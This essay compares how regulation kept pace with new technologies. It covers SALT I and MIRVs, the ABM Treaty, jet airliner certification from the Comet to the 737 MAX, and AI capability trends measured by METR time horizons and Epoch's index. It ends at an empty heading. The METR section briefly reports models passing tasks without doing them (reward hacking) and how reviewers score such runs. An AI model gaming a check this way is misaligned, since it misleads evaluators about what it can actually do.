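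Kissinger also wrote to Nixon on 13 July 1970 about the danger that Soviet MIRVs would pose to American silos, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), a post by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon. Kissinger had expected the Soviets to refuse the American offer of that April. Its inspection clause let the administration satisfy a Congress that wanted a ban without risking one. Advisers outside the government, including a committee chaired by the lawyer John McCloy, had told Nixon that the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled Kissinger joking to him that it was clever of the Soviets to propose banning something only the Americans had.

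The Nixon administration wanted multiple warheads (MIRVs) partly because the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year and Congress was unwilling to pay for a matching number. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later wrote that MIRVs were the only feasible response. Nixon also wanted to recover some of the nuclear superiority that the United States had lost during the 1960s. Smith warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and a ceiling on launchers did make it more valuable to improve each launcher.

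In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon concludes that technology explains when MIRVs appeared but not why the two sides built so many. That seems right, and it means speed still played a part, though a smaller one. Testing moved so quickly that a government that wanted a ban would have had to act within months of taking office. Nixon's government did not try, and after that it had far less to bargain with.

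American leaders did not seek a ban on MIRVs, and it is much less certain whether an attempt would have succeeded. Kieninger's sources are American, and he acknowledges that nobody knows if the Soviet government would have accepted Smith's freeze. The Soviet proposal of 1970 did not restrict testing, which suggests that Moscow was not ready to stop while it was behind. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of SALT I. Yet he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a MIRV ban and a tight limit on ABM systems and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

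### The ABM Treaty

The same talks did restrain another new technology, missile defense. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed together with SALT I, allowed each side two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. Nixon's Safeguard system was planned to have 12. The treaty held back deployment but did not stop research, and it remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

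Both countries were working on missile defences during the negotiations. The Soviet Union had been building its Moscow system since the mid-1960s, and Nixon had announced Safeguard in March 1969. A limit on these defences was possible because both sides could see advantages in it. The Soviet leaders wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences and twice offered a separate ABM agreement in 1970. Kissinger turned them down because he wanted limits on Soviet offensive missiles in return. In the United States, Safeguard was so unpopular that a Senate attempt to block it in August 1969 failed by a single vote. It also looked like poor value, since a few hundred interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads.

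MIRVs were cheap and the United States was years ahead, so a ban would have taken away an advantage it was about to gain. Neither side had a lead in ABM systems that it was eager to protect. Verification does not explain why ABM systems were limited and MIRVs were not, because McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban on either technology without inspectors.

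Even on missile defence, Nixon stopped short of a complete ban. When the head of the Soviet delegation explored the idea in July 1971, Smith wanted to propose a ban at once, but Nixon refused because he wanted to keep Safeguard. The original argument for MIRVs was that American missiles needed several warheads to get past Soviet defences. The limit Nixon accepted removed that argument, but both countries went on deploying MIRVs.

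## How aviation rules adapted to the jet airliner

Aviation authorities must certify a new type of airliner before it may carry passengers, so they can slow the arrival of new designs to a pace their rules can handle. The SALT negotiators could not stop either side from testing a new missile during the talks, and AI developers can mostly release a model without asking anyone. Jet airliners tested the certification system in the 1950s because they flew much faster and higher than the aircraft for which officials had written the rules.

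### Record speeds and airliner speeds

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the average rise in the official airspeed record at 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record by a margin that would have taken 19 years at that rate. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 mph a year, eight times as fast as before. AI Impacts took the figures from a Wikipedia list without checking them, but errors in the list are unlikely to explain such a large change.

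Many people in the industry thought airliners would follow. According to *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* in *Invention & Technology*, there was "every reason to expect this pace to continue". In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg predicted that supersonic aircraft would probably carry most long-haul passengers.

Airliners did get much faster until 1958, and then they stopped. The speeds below come from The Geography of Transport Systems, a reference website.

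| Airliner | Entered service | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 (piston) | 1935 | 346 |
| Douglas DC-7 (piston) | 1953 | 555 |
| Boeing 707 (jet) | 1958 | 897 |
| Boeing 747 (jet) | 1970 | 907 |
| Boeing 787 (jet) | 2012 | 902 |
| Airbus A350 (jet) | 2015 | 902 |

Airliner speed rose by about 24 km/h a year from the DC-3 to the 707, then by 5 km/h in total over the next 57 years. If the earlier trend had continued, the A350 would fly at about 2,260 km/h, slightly faster than the supersonic Concorde.

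Sources differ on whether airliners have become slightly faster or slightly slower since the first jets. The IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* gives about 450 knots (830 km/h) for the first jets and 500 knots (930 km/h) for most of the fleet in the late 1990s. The MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009) gives 525 knots for the 707 and 480 to 510 for later airliners. Either way, the change is small compared with the 62% gain in speed from the DC-7 to the 707.

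### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor quoted by the MIT School of Engineering, says the main reason is fuel economy. A jet engine uses less fuel for the same thrust if it pushes a lot of air gently instead of a little air hard. Newer engines have intakes nearly ten feet across, more than twice as wide as older ones, and send up to 93% of the air around the turbine instead of through it. These engines work best at somewhat lower speeds. A slower aircraft can also have less swept wings, which make it lighter and cheaper.

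The speed of sound, or Mach 1, is a further obstacle. Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so parts of the flow become supersonic before the aircraft does, and drag rises steeply. Boeing designed the Sonic Cruiser to fly at Mach 0.98. According to The NESS (2017), a sceptics' blog, the company cancelled it in 2002 and turned to the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85.

Airliner speed is limited partly by economics and partly by law. Concorde flew at just over Mach 2 from 1976 to 2003, so engineers could have built faster airliners. But it burned a lot of fuel per passenger and served a small, wealthy market. Many countries also banned supersonic flight over their territory because of the sonic boom, which Drela calls "pretty much a show-stopper".

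Airliners kept improving in other ways for a while. A 747 could produce about three and a half times as many passenger-kilometres a year as a 707 flying the same number of hours, mainly because it had more seats. That is a doubling about every six and a half years between 1958 and 1970. The Airbus A380 of 2007 could produce only about 50% more than the first 747, so this growth also slowed sharply. Since then most gains have been in range and fuel consumption.

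### What the Comet's certificate did not cover

The first jet airliner was the de Havilland Comet, which British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) put into service between London and Johannesburg on 2 May 1952. NASA's *Golden Era of Aeronautics, Part One* (2012) gives its cruising speed as about 500 mph (800 km/h).

The Comet differed from earlier airliners much more in cruising altitude than in speed. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* puts its gain in speed at nearly 50%, whereas the DC-3 had doubled the speed of the airliners before it. Jet engines were economical only at high altitude, so de Havilland designed the Comet to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day. At that height the cabin has to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The difference in the Comet was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual.

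De Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946 and flew a prototype in July 1949. Britain's Air Registration Board allowed test flights under special certificates and approved a full certificate of airworthiness only in early 1952. Nearly three years passed between the first flight and the first paying passengers, and the manufacturer spent much of that time testing.

The board required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure, and to show no permanent damage at 1.33 times that pressure. ICAO's standards were the same. De Havilland went further, designing the cabin for 2.5 times its working pressure and testing sections of it to twice its working pressure. The company and the board both believed that a cabin that passed such a test would not fail from fatigue, the cracking of metal under thousands of repetitions of a load it could easily bear once. A pressurised cabin undergoes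 one such load on every flight.

Engineers had learned between 1949 and 1951 that turbulence could wear out an aircraft's wings. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) found that nobody had realised until about the middle of 1952 that cabins needed tests for similar wear. The Comet had begun carrying passengers only a few weeks earlier.

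The board reacted fairly quickly, proposing in June 1953 that manufacturers load a cabin 15,000 times to somewhat above its working pressure. De Havilland began its own test the next month, but only to working pressure. By September a front section of the cabin had withstood about 18,000 loadings, including some from earlier tests, before it cracked at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring because the company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights in its working life, and none had made more than about 800.

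The test was misleading because de Havilland had already used the same section for strength tests. Pumping it up to twice the working pressure had slightly stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, which reduced the stress there whenever the cabin was pressurised again. The Comets that BOAC flew had not been through this, so their windows were much weaker than those in the test section.

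### Two losses and a water tank

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights at once, but the minister of transport did not withdraw the certificate. A committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the board listed possible causes, judged fire the most likely, and ordered dozens of changes. It considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, admitted that nobody had explained the crash but recommended that the Comet return to normal service. Flights resumed on 23 March.

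Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. This time the minister withdrew the certificate.

A Comet crash a year earlier may have been a warning. The aircraft broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed the weather or the pilot's reaction to it, and the British inquiry saw no sufficient reason to doubt this. But the Air Safety Board had already told the minister that the Calcutta and Elba crashes might have shared a cause.

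Sir Arnold Hall, director of the government's aircraft research centre at Farnborough, decided on 18 April to test a whole cabin for fatigue. His staff put a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights into a tank, filled both with water, then pumped more into the cabin and let it out to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. They used water because it hardly compresses. A cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb if it burst, destroying the evidence. They also bent the wings repeatedly to imitate gusts.

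The cabin failed after the equivalent of 1,830 more flights, or 3,060 in all. The split began at the corner of a window, where instruments then showed a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch, two-thirds of the metal's breaking strength. The aircraft lost at Elba had made 1,290 flights and the one lost near Naples 900. Both had made fewer flights than the test cabin withstood, but the inquiry's advisers expected the lifetimes of identical cabins to vary by a factor of nine or more. Wreckage later recovered from the sea near Elba had fatigue cracks beside a similar window in the roof.

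The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cohen, reported on 1 February 1955. It concluded that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft and had probably destroyed the Naples one, for which less wreckage was available. It blamed neither de Havilland nor the board, because both had followed what engineers then thought was good practice. It recommended much wider use of instruments to measure stress and thought that manufacturers would probably need to test two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue.

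A British rule of July 1956 explicitly required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". The rule came 27 months after the Naples crash and about four years after engineers had recognised the problem.

A rule adopted sooner probably would not have saved the Comet if it had resembled the June 1953 proposal, because de Havilland's test section survived more than the proposed number of loadings, although at a lower pressure. The cause of the failure was a detail about testing that few people thought important. The company's chief structural engineer knew that earlier overloading might lengthen a test section's life, but he thought the margin was large enough for this not to matter.

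A stricter system might have required a fatigue test on a new cabin before the Comet entered service, but only if officials had suspected the problem some years earlier or demanded tests for problems nobody had yet identified. According to the FAA's accident study, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a British rule of January 1948 already required the probability of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote". The Comet did not meet this rule, but nobody knew how to check.

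The Comet returned to airline service in 1958 as the redesigned Comet 4. By then the Soviet Tu-104 was in service, and in October the American airline Pan Am began flying the Boeing 707 across the Atlantic. According to the FAA, the way engineers designed aircraft also changed. De Havilland had given each critical part a "safe life", after which an airline had to repair or replace it. Boeing used a "fail-safe" approach, in which other parts carry the load if one breaks and the structure stops cracks from spreading. Current rules combine the two in a standard called damage tolerance, under which an aircraft must remain safe with a crack of a given size until its next inspection.

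### The American rules for turbine aircraft

In the United States, the Civil Aeronautics Board set the requirements for airliners in Part 4b of its regulations, and the Civil Aeronautics Administration certified aircraft against them. By the mid-1950s the board had revised much of Part 4b for jets, but the sections on performance, such as take-off distance and rate of climb, were nearly twelve years old.

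The board also had a problem with timing. Under Part 4b, an aircraft had to meet the rules in force on the day its manufacturer applied for a certificate, so that nobody had to redesign an aircraft partway through certification. By 1957 manufacturers had already applied to certify many turbine aircraft, so an ordinary amendment would have applied to almost none of them.

The Civil Aeronautics Board solved this with a special regulation, *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1957), known as SR-422. It took effect on 27 August 1957 and covered every turbine airliner that did not yet have a certificate, no matter when its maker had applied. Pan Am's first 707 passengers flew 14 months later.

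The main change in SR-422 was to require manufacturers to show that an aircraft performed adequately at every temperature at which airlines would use it. The old rules judged most performance at a standard temperature, but jet engines produce less thrust in hot air, so an airliner could comply and still climb poorly on a hot afternoon. The board lowered the minimum climb figures because aircraft now had to meet them on hot days as well. It also began to express climb as a slope instead of in feet per minute, since the old measure had been stricter for aircraft with higher stalling speeds. The board kept its old treatment of landing distance because long studies had not produced a satisfactory method.

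The Civil Aeronautics Board acknowledged that it had little experience with jets and expected to revise the rule. It said it would consider moving the new requirements into the permanent regulations only after practice had confirmed them. The board's *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1958), or SR-422A, followed less than a year later, on 2 July 1958.

Several changes in SR-422A came from problems with using the original:

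- SR-422 told pilots to accelerate to a certain safe speed "on or near the ground", and people interpreted this in ways that made a marked difference to performance. The new version let an aircraft lift off below that speed, within limits, and reach it by a height of 35 feet.
- The old take-off distance assumed that one engine had failed. The new version also required a 15% margin over the distance needed with all engines working.
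- Jet engines take several seconds to reach full power. The minimum climb after an abandoned landing fell from 4% to 3.2%, but the manufacturer had to show it with the thrust available eight seconds after the pilot opened the throttle.

The new version applied to aircraft certified after 30 September 1958. The board judged from its experience certifying aircraft under SR-422 that about two months' notice was enough. The 707 received its certificate on 18 September, so Boeing could choose either version.

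The rule had to be revised as designs changed. SR-422 set different climb requirements for aircraft with two and four engines, but none for those with three. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1963) records that a December 1962 amendment to a later revision, SR-422B, covered three-engined aircraft. The three-engined Boeing 727 entered airline service a little over a year later.

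Congress meanwhile replaced the bodies in charge with the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration. The Federal Aviation Act of August 1958 gave the new agency the power to write and enforce safety rules. Jets were only part of the reason, as the 1956 collision of two piston airliners over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people, had exposed the weakness of air traffic control. The change of agency made little immediate difference to the rules for airliners. In March 1959 the agency published its manual for Part 4b, *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1959), and said it would change references to the old administration as it revised individual pages.

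In 1964 the FAA reorganised its regulations, and Part 4b became Part 25, which still governs large airliners. The version in its *Airworthiness Standards* (2023) had reached Amendment 150, an average of two to three amendments a year.

If a design has an unusual feature that the rules do not cover, the authority can write special conditions for that aircraft alone instead of amending the rules. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards* notice for a small jet called the Javelin, for example, covered engines buried in the fuselage and power-assisted controls, and it applied only to the company that had asked for approval. Special conditions let the authority act before anyone knows whether a new feature will become common enough to need a general rule.

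### How ICAO followed

ICAO adopted its first airworthiness standards, Annex 8 to its convention, in 1949, before the Comet carried passengers. The standards did not yet account for how fatigue could weaken a highly pressurized cabin, as the Comet later showed. In the late 1950s ICAO moved Annex 8 towards broad requirements and left the detailed codes to national authorities, so the technical work on jets stayed mostly with the countries that built them. Annex 6, on operating aircraft, requires airlines to limit an aircraft's weight so that it can still clear obstacles if an engine fails.

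One country's certification rules affect others because states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If a state certified a dangerous aircraft under weaker rules, other countries could refuse to let the aircraft in.

Jets brought a new noise problem to the towns around airports. ICAO's Assembly, in which all member states sit, asked for action in September 1968, and the Council adopted the first noise standards, Annex 16, in April 1971. The United States had issued its own noise rule in 1969. Annex 16 came almost 19 years after the Comet's first passenger flight, but only 31 months after the Assembly's request. The standards covered only new designs, so older and louder jets kept flying.

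ICAO says that a new or amended standard typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption, though this can vary with its urgency. It now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. Its 19-member Air Navigation Commission oversees 17 of the 19 annexes. The commission meets for three nine-week sessions a year, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* reports that the final recommendation comes with an impact assessment and an implementation plan. The Council can refer a matter to the Assembly, which normally meets only once every three years.

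States do not have to ratify each new standard. Once the ICAO Council adopts one by a two-thirds vote, it takes effect unless a majority of member states register their disapproval. A state that cannot or will not comply must tell ICAO how its rules differ, within 60 days in the case of an amendment, and ICAO publishes the differences. This lets ICAO update its rules without waiting for the slowest member, but it also makes the rules less uniform than they look, and a state that fails to report a difference may leave others unaware of it.

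The table compares how long it took to make several rules for jets. For SR-422A it counts from the adoption of the original rule.

| Rule | Start | Adoption or effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cabin fatigue test | June 1953 | July 1956 | 37 months |
| SR-422 | 1956 | July 1957 | About a year |
| SR-422A | July 1957 | July 1958 | 11 months |
| Annex 16 | September 1968 | April 1971 | 31 months |

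Aviation rules kept up with jets partly because new jets took years to develop. De Havilland needed more than five years to get the Comet from the start of design to a full certificate. National authorities and ICAO could each change a rule faster than a manufacturer could develop a new airliner. Manufacturers also had to show their designs to the certifier long before the aircraft carried passengers.

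### Certification today and the 737 MAX

Certification has not become quicker. Boeing applied for approval of the 777 in 1990 and received it in 1995. It applied for approval of the 787 in 2003 and received it in 2011. These periods include Boeing's design, construction and testing, so they do not measure how long officials took to decide. The FAA still judges an airliner by the rules in force when the manufacturer applied, but an application normally lasts only five years, after which the manufacturer has to meet a more recent version.

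A manufacturer can save time by changing an existing aircraft type. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. Under this procedure, parts that had not changed significantly could often continue to meet older rules. The process still took about five years, from early 2012 to March 2017.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail surface to push the nose down in those conditions. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development Boeing gave the software much more power over the tail than originally designed, and some of the FAA officials assessing the aircraft did not know the full extent of the change. Boeing also asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

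On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading led the flight-control software MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, bringing the total killed in the two crashes to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, followed by Europe and then the United States. The FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

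The Comet and the MAX both kept their certificates after an initial crash, and authorities withdrew permission to fly after another. But hardly anyone understood cabin fatigue in 1952, whereas Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS worked and the approval process failed to bring that knowledge together. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation was not new. The Comet inquiry had considered a proposal that inspectors in British factories should work directly for the Air Registration Board, and rejected it because manufacturers had to remain responsible for the quality of their own aircraft.

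Software changes are especially hard to oversee when regulators examine changes according to how significant they look. A larger wing obviously needs new tests, but officials won't know that a revised limit in a few lines of code needs attention unless they are told about it, even though it can alter how an aircraft behaves just as much. In December 2020, 21 months after the Ethiopian crash, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information of this kind to the FAA, including information about systems that act on the controls without a command from the pilot.

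## How fast AI capabilities are improving

AI ability has no natural unit of measurement, unlike cruising speed or explosive yield. Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems, and report the percentage it solves. These scores saturate once models solve nearly all the problems, and a rise from 40% to 50% may not represent as much progress as a rise from 80% to 90%. Two research organisations have tried to build scales that keep rising as models improve. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, and Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index.

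### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current estimates, describes the method. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a goal that a computer can check. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable human timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

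Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of any length L:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ L))

The fit finds a and b for each model. A larger a means a more capable model, and a larger b means that success drops off more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, which is where b × log₂ L equals a. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

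METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, was that it could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% success, but tasks of only 25 minutes with 80% success, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments. These estimates imply that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, so GPT-5 would finish a task of four and a half hours about 36% of the time.

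A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

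### From minutes to a working week

The estimates below come from METR (2026), a January post that introduced a larger task set called Time Horizon 1.1. The ranges show how much an estimate might change with different tasks and runs.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 minutes | 3–12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
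| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

METR's time horizon doubled six and a half times in the 32 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, or about once every five months. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, so its current figures differ.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

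METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks far longer than the old ones, along with some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a 40-hour week in a little over nine months would be slightly faster than that, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

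### Why the doubling times disagree

METR has published several doubling times, and people quote all of them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) it was about seven months for models since 2019, with a hint of acceleration after 2024. The January 2026 post gives these figures, in days:

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
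| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

A later starting date gives a shorter doubling time because horizons grew faster in the later years. Changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time, even for the same models. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks this happened because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The effect does not show in the first row because METR reused its old scores for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

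The differences between doubling times on the old and new tasks are also within the margin of error. For models since 2023, METR's range is 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 on the new ones. The newest figure, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR measured in January, so it is no evidence that time horizons grew faster in 2026 than in the two years before.

METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It sees no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Small changes in the data can greatly change the ceiling estimated by fitting an S-curve to the early part of a trend, and this method badly underestimated the ceiling for computer chips.

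### How far to trust the horizons

METR's evidence is weakest on its longest tasks. In the January set, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranges from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of about two doublings, or about nine months of progress.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analyst who posts as ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

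An error that multiplies the length of every task by the same amount would not change the doubling time, because it leaves the ratios between the horizons the same. Errors that are proportionally larger for longer tasks would change it. These could arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test, or if experts misjudge long tasks more than short ones. The doubling time is therefore least certain for the newest models, which do long tasks.

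METR also has to decide what counts as success. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Software and staff look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. Counting such a run as a failure gives a lower time horizon than counting it as a success. These decisions matter more for the strongest models, because they fail so few tasks that a handful of disputed runs can shift the curve.

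The 80% horizon is the more relevant measure for a user who needs reliable work. GPT-5's was 2.5 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, a lag of about 13 months at the 165-day doubling time METR measured on the same tasks. METR says the two trends are very similar, so the 80% horizon is growing at about the same rate, but models become dependable for a given job later than the 50% horizon suggests.

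### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are more self-contained than most jobs, and the people it times have no background knowledge of the project, like new employees or freelancers. Its measurements therefore probably overstate how long an experienced employee would need. METR also found that models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less reliable data to explore whether the trend holds in other fields, such as self-driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

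OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks from its own research. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

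This estimate is crude, since each curve has only two points and staff may have given the agents different kinds of task by October. It implies one doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. But two hours is only about a twentieth of a working week. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI and Google data that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening every month, and that at 80% success OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

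Models seem to lag most in judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to appear.

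Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Because a model could improve a great deal and still fall short of that standard, the result is better evidence of how capable models are now than of how fast they are improving.

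### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones, so the index need not hit a ceiling as a single test does. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

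Small gaps on the index may not reflect real differences in capability. Epoch recently changed its statistical method to estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. The change moved most strong models' scores by only about one point. Epoch now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had tied with it for first place in October.

Scores have risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's tracking shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

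### Exponential on one scale and linear on the other

Epoch's measure of AI capabilities rises 14 points a year, which is linear growth, while METR's doubles every few months, which is exponential. Both cover the same models over roughly the same years, and the growth looks different because the two organizations number their scales differently.

Steady progress multiplies METR's horizon, which is a length of time, so the horizon's logarithm rises at a constant rate, as the index does. In a year, the index rises by roughly 14 points and the horizon doubles about three times, so one doubling corresponds to between four and five points. Readers can use this ratio to predict next year's horizon from the index, although Naam criticises such extrapolations for overstating what models can do on real research.

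The doubling-time formula doesn't work on the index itself, because percentage changes are only meaningful on a scale with a true zero. The zero on Epoch's scale is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A rise from 155 to 169 is 9%, which would give a meaningless doubling time of eight years and put AI among the energy technologies that Koh and Magee tracked.

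Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show whether AI is improving exponentially. That would require a scale on which each extra unit always meant the same amount of extra ability. Benchmark scores do not provide one, because a small rise in a score might reflect a large gain in ability or hardly any. Lewis accepts that a better score usually indicates a better model, so measures can rank models even if they cannot show how far apart they are.

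If he is right, comparisons between AI and older technologies are weaker. One such comparison uses METR's measure of AI capability, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, about four times as fast as the yield-to-weight ratio of nuclear weapons doubled between 1945 and 1960. Only the record yield between 1951 and 1954, when designers moved to fusion, doubled nearly as quickly.

Dates are more robust than ratios like these, because a model passes a given level of ability on the same day whichever scale people use. Someone who wrote a rule in March 2023 based on what GPT-4 could do would, in less than two years, have faced models that could do tasks about 17 times as long. The number 17 depends on METR's scale, but the rule's assumptions would have gone out of date just as quickly on any other scale.

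### Has AI made a jump?

The jump measure is the number of years of earlier progress that a single advance equaled. The obvious candidate in AI is o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The difference between models released before and after it sets an upper limit on the size of the jump. On METR's new tasks, with the same testing software, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months after GPT-4o, had one of about 56 minutes.

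That gain is 3.2 doublings, which would have taken about 21 months at one doubling every 196 days. The jump from o1-preview alone must be smaller, because other models released in those nine months also contributed.

The gain looks more like a jump when compared only with the period just before it. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the time horizon grew from 3.5 to 6 minutes in 14 months, a rate of one doubling every 18 months. At that rate, the same gain would have taken nearly five years. That is still only about half of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a jump, and a trend based on two models is very weak evidence.

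Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. It came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

The jump measure divides an advance by the earlier rate of progress, so a technology that is already improving quickly will hardly ever register a jump. At one doubling every 196 days, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon about 400,000 times. To register a ten-year jump from GPT-4o's six minutes, a single new model would have needed to do tasks that take a person about 20 working years. Explosives made an enormous jump in 1945 partly because they had improved so little in the previous thousand years.

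### Signs of a recent acceleration

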